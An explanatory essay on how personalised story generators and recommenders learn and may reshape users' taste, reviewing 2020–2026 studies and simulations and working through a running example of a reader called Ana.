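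A system that learns from recent choices has few of them to learn from. In *PALATE*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly such a system can perform. PALATE offers a person several retouched versions of a portrait and predicts which one they will like best. The "taste evolution" in its name refers to rounds of training that pool what the system has learned from many users. The researchers did not study how anyone's taste changed over time.

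Twenty-five volunteers ranked three professional retouchings of each of 1,000 portraits. PALATE's score for a version has three parts:

score = score shared by everyone + adjustment for a group with similar taste + adjustment for the person

The researchers tested the model on six volunteers and 200 portraits left out of training. Without any rankings from the volunteer, the shared and group parts predicted 72.83 per cent of a volunteer's choices between two versions of a portrait. PickScore, a general model of image preferences, predicted 58.06 per cent. The shared part alone reached 71.83 per cent, so most of the advantage over PickScore came from learning about retouching in general. Using the wrong group lowered accuracy to 69.92 per cent.

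Wang and colleagues then added the personal adjustment, fitted to 50 rankings from each new person, and accuracy fell to 71.85 per cent. The adjustment consists of 128 numbers, and 50 rankings of three pictures each give only 150 comparisons, many of which overlap. With so little data, the fit can easily reflect chance features of the pictures that person saw.

A more cautious version starts from the person's group, limits the size of the adjustment and shrinks it further when there are few rankings. With the same 50 rankings it reached 72.94 per cent, 0.11 points more than with none. The gain is tiny, but if an operator refits Ana's record every week without limiting how far a few choices can move it, the update may make the generator worse at predicting her choices.

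### Testing whether assistants respond to a changed preference

A story generator built on a chat assistant may store Ana's old conversations, or notes on them, rather than a preference vector. A language model then draws on this record when it writes. Three projects in 2026 tested whether such assistants stop acting on preferences the user no longer has.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some preferences change after a life event, which the user mentions without stating the new preference. For example, one user likes philosophical questions and answers until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct advice. The assistant must pick the best of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

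*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from 30 days of real social media activity. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws artificial users from the pool. A language model then gives each of 200 such users a personality, messages and conversations. The test of changed preferences checks whether an assistant keeps bringing up short-term interests, such as planning a cruise, after they have ended.

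In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant changes its approach when it has reason to doubt a stored preference. They simulated 250 users in five languages, with scripted points where a settled preference became uncertain or was replaced by a new one.

| Test | Users | Changes | Commonest failure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
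| Li and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated, at a rate set from surveys of real people | Choosing the reply that fits the old preference | 29% of wrong answers (25% if errors were evenly spread) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Artificial, drawn from pooled real records | End of short-term interests | Acting on an interest that has ended | 26–51% of answers |
| Dey and colleagues | Simulated | Scripted | Acting directly on the stored preference | 59% of replies when it was uncertain, 52% after it had changed |

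The first percentage counts only wrong answers, while the other two count all answers of a certain kind, so the three can't be used to rank the tests or the assistants.

The HorizonBench result is also weaker than it first appears. The language model o3 wrote about a quarter of the questions, and for these the outdated reply made up 38.2 per cent of wrong answers. For the questions that two other models wrote, it made up 25.7 and 24.6 per cent, almost exactly what evenly spread errors would give. The 25 assistants were right about 25.1 per cent of the time when a preference had changed and 27.9 per cent when it had not. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the user preferred at all. The best assistant, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 per cent overall. (Some scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models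 had got wrong without the history.)

A follow-up test gives better evidence that the assistants have trouble with changes in preference. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27 per cent correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The assistants could use a new preference when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from an event.

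People found the inference easier. In a separate check, three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event. A majority of them picked the intended new preference for 86.7 per cent of 60 questions. Their task was simpler, though, because they chose from named preferences and didn't have to work out which reply expressed which preference.

When a program searched the history and gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten messages that best matched the question, the model's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40 and 42 per cent, depending on the search method. One common method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, less often than a random selection would have. In Ana's case, for example, a search for remarks about prose style would probably miss the conversation in which she mentioned joining a reading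 group.

The way an assistant stores its notes also affects how often it uses outdated interests. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 did this in about 26 per cent of cases when it worked from a written summary that it kept revising, and in 51 per cent when it used Mem0, a memory that stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the request. An old fact about cruises still matches a question about holidays after the cruise is over, so it can still be retrieved.

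In Dey and colleagues' study, human judges chose replies that acted on a preference 90 per cent of the time when it was settled. When it was uncertain, 82 per cent of their choices went to replies that asked about it, checked whether it still held or offered alternatives. When the eight assistants wrote freely, they used an approach the judges favoured in 83 per cent of cases for settled preferences, 37 per cent for uncertain ones and 48 per cent for changed ones.

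The assistants were much better at recognising a suitable approach than at using one. When they chose from four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one more than 80 per cent of the time, even when preferences were uncertain or had changed. Giving them instructions or examples helped little and often made them cautious even about settled preferences. Additional training worked better. In four smaller models, rewarding the approaches that people preferred in each situation led to suitable replies 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for the best ordinary training.

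### How much of this concerns real changes of taste

None of these five projects followed real people's taste in art, music or prose for months. PrefGen and PALATE deal with aesthetic taste but treat it as fixed. The three tests of assistants cover changing preferences, but their users are simulated or artificial, and many of the preferences concern things like advice, food and travel.

PersonaMem-v3's records suggest that interests shift within a month. Of 1,554 sustained interests, 77 per cent kept getting renewed attention, 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent were emerging and 1 per cent came in short bursts. But each artificial user combines records from several people, so an interest that seems to fade may belong to someone whose activity appears less often later in the month. Attention can also fall because of satiation, without a lasting change in taste.

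The closest thing to long-term evidence is the survey Li and colleagues used to set their rate of change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences seven times. They also named an event they expected in the next two weeks and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 events analysed, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a 7-point scale.

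Some of those movements were probably noise. If the ratings were as noisy as Ana's, with a standard deviation of 1 point, two or more of six ratings would move that far by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A comparison with events that people cancelled would help separate noise from real change. Media and content was only one of the survey's 13 categories, and 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training. An operator therefore shouldn't use 17.5 per cent as an estimate of how often readers change their taste in prose.

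### Finding outdated and overreacting records in a log

The operator can look for both errors in his own records. Either one will make Ana abandon more stories, so a fall in the number she finishes doesn't tell him whether to update faster or more slowly. The direction of the errors is more informative. For each session, he can calculate:

miss = measured gap − estimate before the session

If the record is out of date, the predictions keep missing in the same direction. For example, Ana rates ornate passages higher than predicted on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. She may also keep making the same correction, such as asking for more description. With a drift variance of 0.1 and a weight of only 0.095, consecutive misses have a correlation of 0.28.

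If the system overreacts, the misses tend to change direction. Suppose Ana's gap is −1.5, and one evening she asks for an extravagantly Gothic story to read aloud as a joke at a friend's birthday. She enjoys it, and her measured gap that evening is 3. A weight of 0.27 raises the estimate by 1.2 points, to about −0.3. The next stories are too ornate for her and she rejects them. After five ordinary sessions, the estimate is still about 0.25 points too high. A weight of 0.095 would have raised it by only 0.4 that evening.

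Overreaction is harder to detect statistically than an outdated record. With a drift variance of 0.01 and a weight of 0.27, the correlation between consecutive misses is only −0.12. The chance error in such a correlation is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of sessions, so the correlation reaches twice its chance error after about 280 sessions for the overreacting record, compared with about 50 for the outdated one. The operator should therefore choose the weight by pooling the logs of many readers and checking whether a different weight would have predicted their next sessions better.

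He can handle unusual requests separately. The birthday story should be as Gothic as Ana wants, but the system can leave that session out of her lasting record, or limit how much any one unusual session can change it. If she keeps asking for Gothic stories in the following weeks, the ordinary updates will pick up the change.

A clear statement of preference deserves more weight than a rating. If Ana writes that she has come to enjoy long, ornate sentences, the system might treat this as a measurement with a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 1. With a drift variance of 0.01, the formula then gives it a weight of about 0.51, more than five times that of an ordinary session. The operator can also ask her when several misses in a row err in the same direction, but should do so sparingly, since people in Dey and colleagues' study wanted an assistant to act without asking when a preference was settled.

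## Working out whether model and taste will reinforce each other

A good update weight helps a generator follow Ana's taste, but it doesn't show whether the generator is also changing her taste. If it is, the two form a feedback loop. Whether the loop fades or grows depends on how fast her taste adapts, how quickly she tires of a style and how much of the training data comes from elsewhere. The works discussed here study this with proofs and computer simulations. None observed a real person's taste changing, so their results apply to Ana only if their assumptions about people are right.

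### Two updates in each round

Wei and colleagues model a platform that repeatedly retrains its generator on the outputs its users pick. In each round the generator offers a few outputs and the user picks one. The generator trains on the picks, and the user's taste then moves towards what the new generator tends to produce. The first equation updates the generator:

new share of a kind of output = (1 − s) × its share in the reference data + s × its share among the picks

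Here s is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks. Reference data are works from outside the loop, such as stories by human authors. The second equation updates the user:

new taste = (1 − g) × old taste + g × average features of the new generator's output

This is the mere exposure equation described earlier, with the generator's average output in place of a single work. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, or its extension to more than two options, after the model multiplies each difference in scores by a number called the sharpness. (The sharpness is 1 divided by the temperature.)

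The model also assumes that the retrained generator reproduces its training mix exactly, that a single preference vector represents all users, and that only the generator's output affects their taste, which leaves out friends, critics and other reading. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) argue that existing models of cultural consumption can't explain how exposure, social influence, gatekeeping institutions and algorithms act together, and the same objection applies to this model.

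### Ana's first rounds

Suppose Ana is the generator's only user and every story is either plain or ornate. Her weights are 0.55 for plain and 0.45 for ornate, so she slightly prefers plain prose, but 90 per cent of the generator's stories are ornate. The generator offers her two stories at a time and trains only on her picks (s = 1). The sharpness is 1, and her taste moves 10 per cent of the way towards the generator's output in each round (g = 0.1).

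When a pair contains one story of each kind, Ana picks the ornate one 47.5 per cent of the time. But only 18 per cent of pairs are mixed. In 81 per cent both stories are ornate, so she has to pick an ornate one:

ornate share among the picks = 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.475 = 0.8955

Her picks therefore barely change the generator. Meanwhile, her own ornate weight rises to 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.8955 = 0.495. Repeating the two steps gives the following results:

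| Round | Ornate share of output | Ana's plain weight | Ana's ornate weight | Ornate share if her taste were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.465 | 0.535 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.236 | 0.764 | 0.846 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.086 | 0.914 | 0.771 |

After two rounds Ana leans towards ornate prose, although the generator has barely changed. From then on she picks ornate stories more often, their share of the output begins to rise, and by the twentieth round she almost never sees a plain one. In this model her taste would have stayed at 0.55 without the generator, so this is a case of reshaping.

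If her taste were fixed, her slight preference for plain prose would gradually reduce the share of ornate stories, which would fall below half after about 45 rounds and eventually approach zero. That isn't a perfect outcome either, because she would end up with almost no ornate stories despite picking the ornate one from a mixed pair nearly half the time.

The result depends heavily on how fast her taste adapts. At 1 per cent a round, she starts to prefer ornate prose after 13 rounds, when 87 per cent of the stories are still ornate, so ornate prose wins again. At 0.1 per cent, the generator's stories become mostly plain before her taste has moved far, and plain prose wins. The starting mix also matters. At an adaptation rate of 10 per cent, ornate prose wins if it makes up 60 per cent of the stories at the start, but loses at 55 per cent.

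The problem arises partly because retraining treats every pick as a sign of Ana's preference, even when both stories were equally ornate and she had no alternative. Fitting a preference vector to her choices avoids this, because the model can't learn about her taste for ornateness from two stories that don't differ in it. An operator who retrains the generator directly can instead make sure that every pair contains one ornate story and one plain one. Then 47.5 per cent of her first-round picks would be ornate, and so would 47.5 per cent of the new generator's stories.

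### When one kind of output takes over

Wei and colleagues prove that a generator trained only on the outputs a user picks can keep producing a mixture only if the user likes every kind of output in it equally. For any kind of output, the loop can also end with the generator producing only that kind and the user's taste matching it completely. This will happen if that kind is already common enough and the user's taste is already close enough to it.

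The proof covers only starting points near the end state. For Ana, that means an ornate share above about 95 per cent and an ornate weight above about 0.82. She meets both conditions after 14 rounds. Before then, the only way to tell where she is heading is to work through the arithmetic round by round.

The proof also requires each kind to have different features. If the features measure only style, ghost stories and comedies may be equally ornate, and Ana's choices would not lead the model to favour either. The loop could therefore make all the stories ornate without settling on one genre.

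The researchers also ran the loop with real generators but a simulated user. A formula made every selection, and the second equation determined how the user's taste changed. In the main experiment, an image generator started with about equal shares of ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. In each round it produced 10,000 images, the formula selected 5,000, and the generator trained on those. When the simulated user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent over 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the user initially preferred them instead.

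Other generators behaved similarly. With an older type of image generator, aeroplanes made up 58 to 59 per cent of the images after ten rounds in each of three runs. With GPT-2, a small language model, sports stories exceeded 90 per cent of generated news by the tenth round when the simulated user preferred sports.

These experiments are better evidence about retraining than about changing taste. The simulated user's taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the output in each round, or at most 18 per cent over 20 rounds. All the image classes also started out equally common, so the preferred class would have taken over even if taste had stayed fixed. The experiments didn't test a case like Ana's, in which the generator overturns the user's original preference. When Wei and colleagues raised the adaptation rate to 30 per cent, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the user's taste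 first moved towards the even mix of classes in the output.

The equations also predict timing poorly. With the sharpness of 5 used in the main experiment and many candidate images for each pick, the first equation predicts about 94 per cent aeroplanes after a single round. The real generator needed many more rounds to reach that share. One likely reason is that only about 1,000 of the first 10,000 images were aeroplanes, so there may have been too few to pick.

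### Adding works from outside the loop

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has a single stable outcome and reaches it wherever the generator and the user started. Reference works from outside the loop reintroduce every kind of output in each round, which stops a small lead for one kind from growing without limit.

The proof sets a very strict standard for "enough". At Ana's sharpness of 1, her picks would have to make up less than about 0.3 per cent of the training data. At a sharpness of 5, the limit is around one part in ten billion. The researchers describe their constants as worst-case, and their experiments far exceeded these limits. With a sharpness of 5 and picks making up 10 per cent of the training data, the shares of the ten image classes stayed nearly equal, whether the simulated user started out preferring aeroplanes or cats. When picks made up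 half the data, the share of aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent.

For Ana the limit is much easier to meet. With two kinds of story, two stories per choice and a reference set that is half plain and half ornate, the equations have only one stable outcome if:

outside share of the training data > sharpness / (sharpness + 4)

At a sharpness of 1, this means more than 20 per cent. How fast Ana's taste adapts affects how soon she gets there but not the limit. With only 10 per cent from outside, the loop can still end with either 87 per cent ornate stories or 87 per cent plain ones, and Ana's would end with mostly ornate stories.

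A single stable outcome isn't necessarily good for Ana. Suppose half the training data comes from the evenly split reference set. This stops the generator from making her taste ornate, but it will eventually write equal numbers of plain and ornate stories, and Ana, who used to lean plain, will have no preference. If the reference set is instead 55 per cent plain, the share of plain stories and her plain weight both settle at about 57 per cent, close to where she began. At least in this model, then, whoever chooses the reference data also chooses where her taste ends up. A sensible choice would be a sample of what she reads elsewhere.

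The operator can also guarantee a minimum amount of plain prose without predicting Ana's taste. In the worst case, all her picks are ornate and every plain story in the training data comes from the reference set. So:

plain share needed in the reference data = minimum plain share wanted / outside share of the training data

If he wants at least 30 per cent plain stories and 60 per cent of the training data comes from outside, half of the reference set has to be plain.

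Wei and colleagues use the same reasoning to find the cheapest suitable reference data. In one test they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 per cent of the images, and assigned these classes much higher collection costs than aeroplanes or cars. An evenly mixed reference set met the target when it made up 80 per cent of the training data, and cost 65,600 units per round. At half of the training data, it cost 41,000 but missed the target for all four classes. The method chose a reference set made up almost entirely of those four classes, which met the target at a third of the training data and cost 44,043.

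Such guarantees hold only if the generator learns the mix well. GPT-2 produced an uneven mix of news topics even when it trained only on real articles split equally between them. The researchers allowed for this weakness when they tried to keep world news above 15 per cent, but the share still reached only 14 per cent.

### Adding satiation

In this model, as in the mere exposure equation on its own, Ana can't tire of ornate prose. Wei and colleagues discuss versions in which her taste responds less strongly to very different works, or at a rate that depends on how similar the works are to what she likes. But in all of them her taste still moves towards whatever the generator produces.

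A simple way to represent satiation is to subtract a penalty that grows with how much of a style she has been reading:

score of a style = her weight for it − b × its share of recent stories

Suppose the generator keeps producing 90 per cent ornate stories. Exposure alone would eventually make her ornate weight 0.8 higher than her plain weight, but satiation would reduce that gap by 0.8 × b. If b is less than 1, the more common style keeps an advantage and the loop still pushes the mix further towards it. If b is greater than 1, the rarer style gains the advantage and the loop moves back towards an even mix.

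With b at 0.5, the ornate share in Ana's case falls to about 80 per cent before rising again from the ninth round and eventually taking over. An operator who stopped watching after eight rounds would wrongly conclude that her boredom had solved the problem. With b at 1.5, the share falls towards half and stays there.

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that satiation appears and disappears immediately. If satiation built up and wore off slowly, the generator might swing between styles instead of settling. Nobody has measured b for prose, and the Deezer studies mostly concern boredom with single songs, which may build up faster than boredom with a style.

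### Accurate predictions that confirm themselves

Satiation is central to a different loop, in which a platform chooses among existing works instead of generating new ones. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a mathematical model that he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He starts from Becker and Murphy's idea that people build up a stock of past consumption, but drops their assumption that more is always better. In his model, people enjoy a style more as it becomes moderately familiar and less once it becomes too familiar. The platform tries to maximise engagement, or how much people use what it offers.

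One kind of platform in the model accounts for how familiarity works but plans only a short way ahead. Knight notes that platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, whereas liking for a genre may take years to develop. In the earlier example of an acquired taste, Ana began to prefer ornate stories only at the eighth story, so a platform that tested only five would have rejected them.

The other kind of platform treats familiarity as quality. Suppose Ana has read so many plain stories that her enjoyment of them has fallen from 5 to 3.5. The service predicts 3.5 for plain stories and 3 for ornate ones, so it serves plain prose almost every evening and an ornate story once a month to check. Both predictions stay accurate. But a few weeks without plain prose would restore her enjoyment of it, and a longer run of ornate stories would make her like them more. Neither effect appears in the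 service's data, because its own choices keep producing the ratings it predicts. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

Knight's proofs show that a platform like this eventually stops exploring altogether, according to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026). The platform can also alternate between two poor choices, as Ana's service does, showing a good work so often that the person tires of it and a less good one just often enough to confirm its low estimate of that work. Knight checked the proofs with 1,000 simulated trials and recruited no participants.

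His most surprising result is that a moderate amount of random error in the platform's predictions can make people better off. The error sometimes puts an unfamiliar work at the top of the list, so people take a break from their favourite and have a chance to develop a liking for something new. With too much error, the platform loses the benefit of knowing what people like.

Suppose Ana's service adds a random error to each of its two predictions every evening. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the ornate story gets the higher prediction about once in 5,000 evenings. If the standard deviation is 0.35, it does so about one evening in six. If a tenth of her stock of experience with ornate prose fades each evening, one ornate story every six evenings would raise her enjoyment of ornate prose from 3 to only about 3.9. That is more than she enjoys the plain stories she has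 tired of, so the service would begin to serve more ornate prose, and her enjoyment of it could keep growing. But she would still prefer plain stories that she enjoys at 5.

Random error therefore helps only if it is large enough and the current favourite has become stale. A deliberate run of ornate stories would be more reliable, because less of Ana's experience would fade between them. Knight recommends that platforms plan further ahead, track how familiar people are with each style, and explore more than short tests would justify.

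His real-world examples are suggestive but don't test the model. He argues that an algorithm controlling all music discovery in 1978 would have dropped hip-hop because listeners used to disco and funk didn't take to it at first, but nobody can test that claim. He also blames overexposure for the decline of superhero films, but the fact that no superhero film earned more than $700 million in 2025 could equally reflect weaker films or stronger competition. The model also assumes that the platform controls all exposure to art, whereas Ana can borrow a novel from a friend.

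Engagement can mislead a company in another way. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, people engaged more with a recommender that strongly favoured its highest-scoring works, especially when the mere exposure effect was strong. This was partly because the recommender had strengthened their preferences. A company could easily take the higher engagement as proof that it had learned what its users liked.

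### Simulations of narrowing

Other researchers have simulated loops with many users, starting from real records of what people bought or played. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchases in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They found that recommendations made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular items. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the added variety, and light buyers' purchases changed little.

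*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to music. The researchers removed less active users, which left 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. They then simulated two years of these users' choices with eight recommenders that retrained every month. For each choice, a user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently from popular items, past favourites and a few unknown ones. The researchers varied the share of recommended choices from 0 to 100 per cent.

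They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person chooses each of her items equally often and approaches 1 as a few items dominate. They also calculated the coefficient for all users together to measure how concentrated overall demand was.

The effects depended on both the recommender and the data. With the recommender SpectralCF, the overall coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when users took every recommendation. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller. On Last.fm, more listeners reached obscure artists with ItemKNN, a simpler recommender that suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different users' purchases on Amazon, while the overlap on Last.fm never rose by more than about 15 per cent.

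When the Gini coefficient showed more variety, it didn't always mean that people had found anything new. Last.fm users who got recommendations from SpectralCF spread their plays more evenly, but mostly among artists they already listened to. Similarly, if Ana's reading became more evenly split between plain and ornate stories because she reread old favourites, an operator might mistake that for exploration.

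Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation month by month, and found that individual variety declined with every recommender on both datasets. They conclude that the greater variety among heavy users of recommendations is an illusion. But variety declined at every level of use, even when the simulated users took no recommendations, so the recommenders may not have caused the decline. The simulated users often returned to past favourites when they chose for themselves. The coefficient also covers a user's whole history, so it may rise only because longer histories contain more repeats.

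In the Last.fm simulation, users who followed more recommendations had more varied listening after two years than users who followed none. Everyone's listening narrowed over time, but it narrowed less with recommendations than it would have without them.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative recommenders, which are closer to a language model, with two conventional ones over 15 simulated rounds of recommendation and retraining, using Amazon data on office products and toys. The generative recommenders give each existing product a sequence of codes and recommend a product by generating its sequence. They don't write stories or make images.

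The generative recommenders usually kept each user's recommendations more varied, and different users' recommendations became similar more slowly. But there was more narrowing when the system assigned codes based on which products the same people bought than when it used the products' descriptions, perhaps because purchase-based codes favour popular products. Larger models preserved more variety.

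The experiment's 5,000 users of office products and 20,000 users of toys were also artificial. A language model simulated each one, using a profile based on a real customer's purchases. The model had to choose one item from every list, so no simulated user could get bored and leave the service. It periodically updated each profile to reflect its choices, but these updates show how a language model describes a change in a customer, which may differ from how people change.

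These results don't support a general rule that personalisation narrows taste. The operator of Ana's service can simulate his own generator, using the mix of stories it actually produces and a range of plausible values for adaptation and satiation. If ornate prose takes over across the whole range, he has good reason to add outside stories before launch. If the result changes within the range, as it does in Ana's case between adaptation rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent, he will have to measure how real readers respond, because more simulation won't resolve the question.

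## Testing whether a model has changed someone's taste

An operator can't tell from real readers' satisfaction alone whether a generator has learned their taste. Ana's ratings of her nightly story might rise over six months because the generator has learned what she likes, but they would also rise if her taste had moved towards what it was already writing.

Suppose that only ornateness matters to Ana and that her weight on it is −1. The generator starts by writing stories with an ornateness of 0.5, so each one scores −0.5. Six months later her stories score 0.5. She also rates passages by human authors at the start and the end, half with an ornateness of 0.8 and half with −0.8:

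| | Ana's weight | Ornateness of her stories | Score of her stories | Gap between ornate and plain passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Later, if the generator learned her taste | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Later, if her taste changed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Her satisfaction rises by the same amount in both cases, but the gap between the human-written passages changes only if her taste does. A service's average satisfaction can rise when neither the generator nor anyone's taste has changed, because dissatisfied readers leave.

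Noise aside, the operator can tell from the gap whether Ana's taste changed, but not why. Either the generator or her reading group could have changed it. To find the cause, he needs to compare readers who used the generator with similar readers who didn't. Random assignment is the best way to do this, because reading groups, holidays and fashions are then equally likely to affect both sets of readers.

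### Twenty sessions of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal, aged 18 to 42, who knew little about electronic music. For the first four weeks of the 12-week study, the researchers only collected participants' Spotify listening records. For the next four, participants listened to a three-minute mix of electronic tracks every weekday, 20 in all. They then went four weeks without mixes before completing a final questionnaire.

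The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups of 55, balanced for familiarity with electronic music and attitudes towards it. One group heard a different genre in each session, from ambient to techno, while the other heard only trance. The analysis covers the 94 people who completed enough of the sessions and questionnaires.

To measure openness, the researchers asked whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, and so on up to every day, giving a score from 0 to 5. Between the first and last questionnaires, the share scoring 3 or more rose from 73 to 86 per cent in the varied group and from 76 to 82 per cent in the trance group. But the evidence for a rise is weak. The median stayed at 4, and across both groups the p-value was 0.10 straight after the sessions and 0.16 a month later, even though the researchers tested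 only for an increase. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that openness fades quickly once people stop hearing the recommendations.

A timed sorting task measured whether people associated the names of electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words. The typical score was slightly positive at first, close to neutral after the sessions (p = 0.02) and still close to neutral a month later (p = 0.05). This change lasted better than the change in openness, but it is harder to interpret because the mixes came without genre labels, so participants may never have connected the word "downtempo" with anything they heard.

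Neither measure showed a difference between the varied group and the trance group. For openness, the estimated difference in change was 0.1 points (standard error 0.27), so the true difference could plausibly be from about −0.4 to 0.6 points. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate effect of variety.

The groups did differ in what they believed about electronic music. Before the sessions, 79 per cent of the varied group disagreed that it mostly uses acoustic instruments. Only about half disagreed just after the sessions and a month later, while the trance group's answers hardly changed. This was one of 16 questions about the settings, sound and artists people associate with the genre, so chance may have played a part, but the result makes sense because trance rarely uses acoustic instruments. People can learn more about what a genre includes without coming to like it.

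Participants' curiosity about the music also didn't match how much they liked it, so an operator who counted clicks as liking would have misread them. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with 9 in the trance group. Yet the varied group seemed to like the mixes slightly less, although that difference wasn't statistically significant, and some of its members opened the playlists even after sessions that most people disliked.

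The study randomly assigned people to hear varied electronic mixes or trance, but its biggest gap is that it had no group that heard no mixes. Participants' answers could have changed even without the mixes. The study ran from May to July, when people may go to more parties and festivals, and participants answered the same questionnaire six times and knew what it was about. In the final survey, they reported appreciating electronic music more than before the study (3.67 against 3.07 on a 5-point scale), but they gave both ratings at the end, so the earlier one depends on memory.

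The researchers also fixed all 20 mixes in advance instead of adapting them to each participant, so the study tests the effect of exposure but not the feedback loop.

### Six weeks with a new genre

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, let people choose a genre they were curious about and gave them playlists from it over six weeks. Participants chose from a list of 13 genres, with those furthest from their current listening at the top. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a starting playlist of either songs typical of the genre or songs from the genre that resembled what the person already played. In three later sessions, participants used a slider to make the next playlist more typical or more personalised.

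The starting playlist nudged participants' slider settings, but the effect soon wore off. On a scale from 0 (most typical) to 1 (most personalised), the two starting playlists were at 0.2 and 0.8. A week later, when participants first set the slider themselves, the groups differed by only about 0.08. The difference disappeared in later sessions.

People's listening shifted slightly toward the chosen genre. Liang and Willemsen described songs by energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound, and measured the distance between each person's most-played Spotify tracks and the genre. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. After six weeks, their tracks were on average 0.034 units closer to the genre, roughly a third of the standard deviation of individual changes. This is strong evidence that listening changed, but the study had no group without the tool,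 and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that outside causes could explain the change.

People who choose a genre out of curiosity might have listened to more of it anyway. Regression to the mean could also contribute, because the list encouraged people to pick genres far from what they happened to be playing that month, and some of that distance would have shrunk as their listening returned to normal.

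Comparing the two starting playlists avoids both problems, because the problems should affect the two groups equally. People who started with the typical playlist moved further towards the genre than the other group, even though the two groups' slider settings no longer differed. This is the study's best evidence that a system's early choices can have a lasting effect on listening.

The shift in participants' most-played tracks is not clear evidence that their taste changed. They were told to listen to the playlists, and those plays probably counted towards their most-played tracks. The shift was smaller for daily Spotify users than for lighter users, which Liang and Willemsen attribute to daily users hearing more music from outside the playlists. If so, some of the shift was just the assigned listening. To separate this from a change in taste, the researchers could have taken the playlists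 away for a month and then asked people to rate unfamiliar songs from the genre.

Participants also judged later playlists better personalised than the first, although they were no more satisfied with them. The fit may well have improved because they had been adjusting the slider, or they may have grown used to the genre.

### What listening records can and can't show

Records from streaming services cover far more people than these experiments. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used 2019 data on over 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks. It compared music that people searched for or collected themselves with music that an algorithm or editor had chosen for radio stations and other playlists. Diversity was measured by how spread out each person's songs were on a map of songs, much as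 Mok and colleagues later did. For the vast majority of subscribers, the music they chose themselves was more diverse. People whose listening became more diverse over a year also shifted towards choosing their own music.

Anderson and colleagues point out that people may use algorithm-driven and self-directed listening for different purposes, so a difference in variety between the two doesn't show that algorithms narrow taste. Suppose Ana asks the generator only for ghost stories at bedtime and finds everything else at the library. Her generated reading is much narrower than the rest, though the generator hasn't changed her taste. Over a year, a change in her taste could also cause a change in how much she uses the generator. If she becomes curious about poetry, which the generator doesn't offer, she will use the generator less because her taste has broadened.

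*Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?* (Koppe, 2021) reports the opposite pattern on Deezer, where users who often followed the algorithm heard a wider variety of music. The researchers counted different tracks per play and looked at how popular the tracks were, but did not consider whether they sounded alike. A listener like the jazz enthusiast described earlier could therefore be diverse by their measure and specialised by Spotify's. Both findings may be correct, but neither shows what the same people would have listened to without an algorithm.

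Stability over time doesn't show whether a model has affected someone's taste. Spotify users' listening diversity in one month had a correlation of 0.72 with their diversity the next month and 0.56 with their diversity a year later. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity is an inherent trait, but diversity would also be stable if the system had entrenched people's listening habits.

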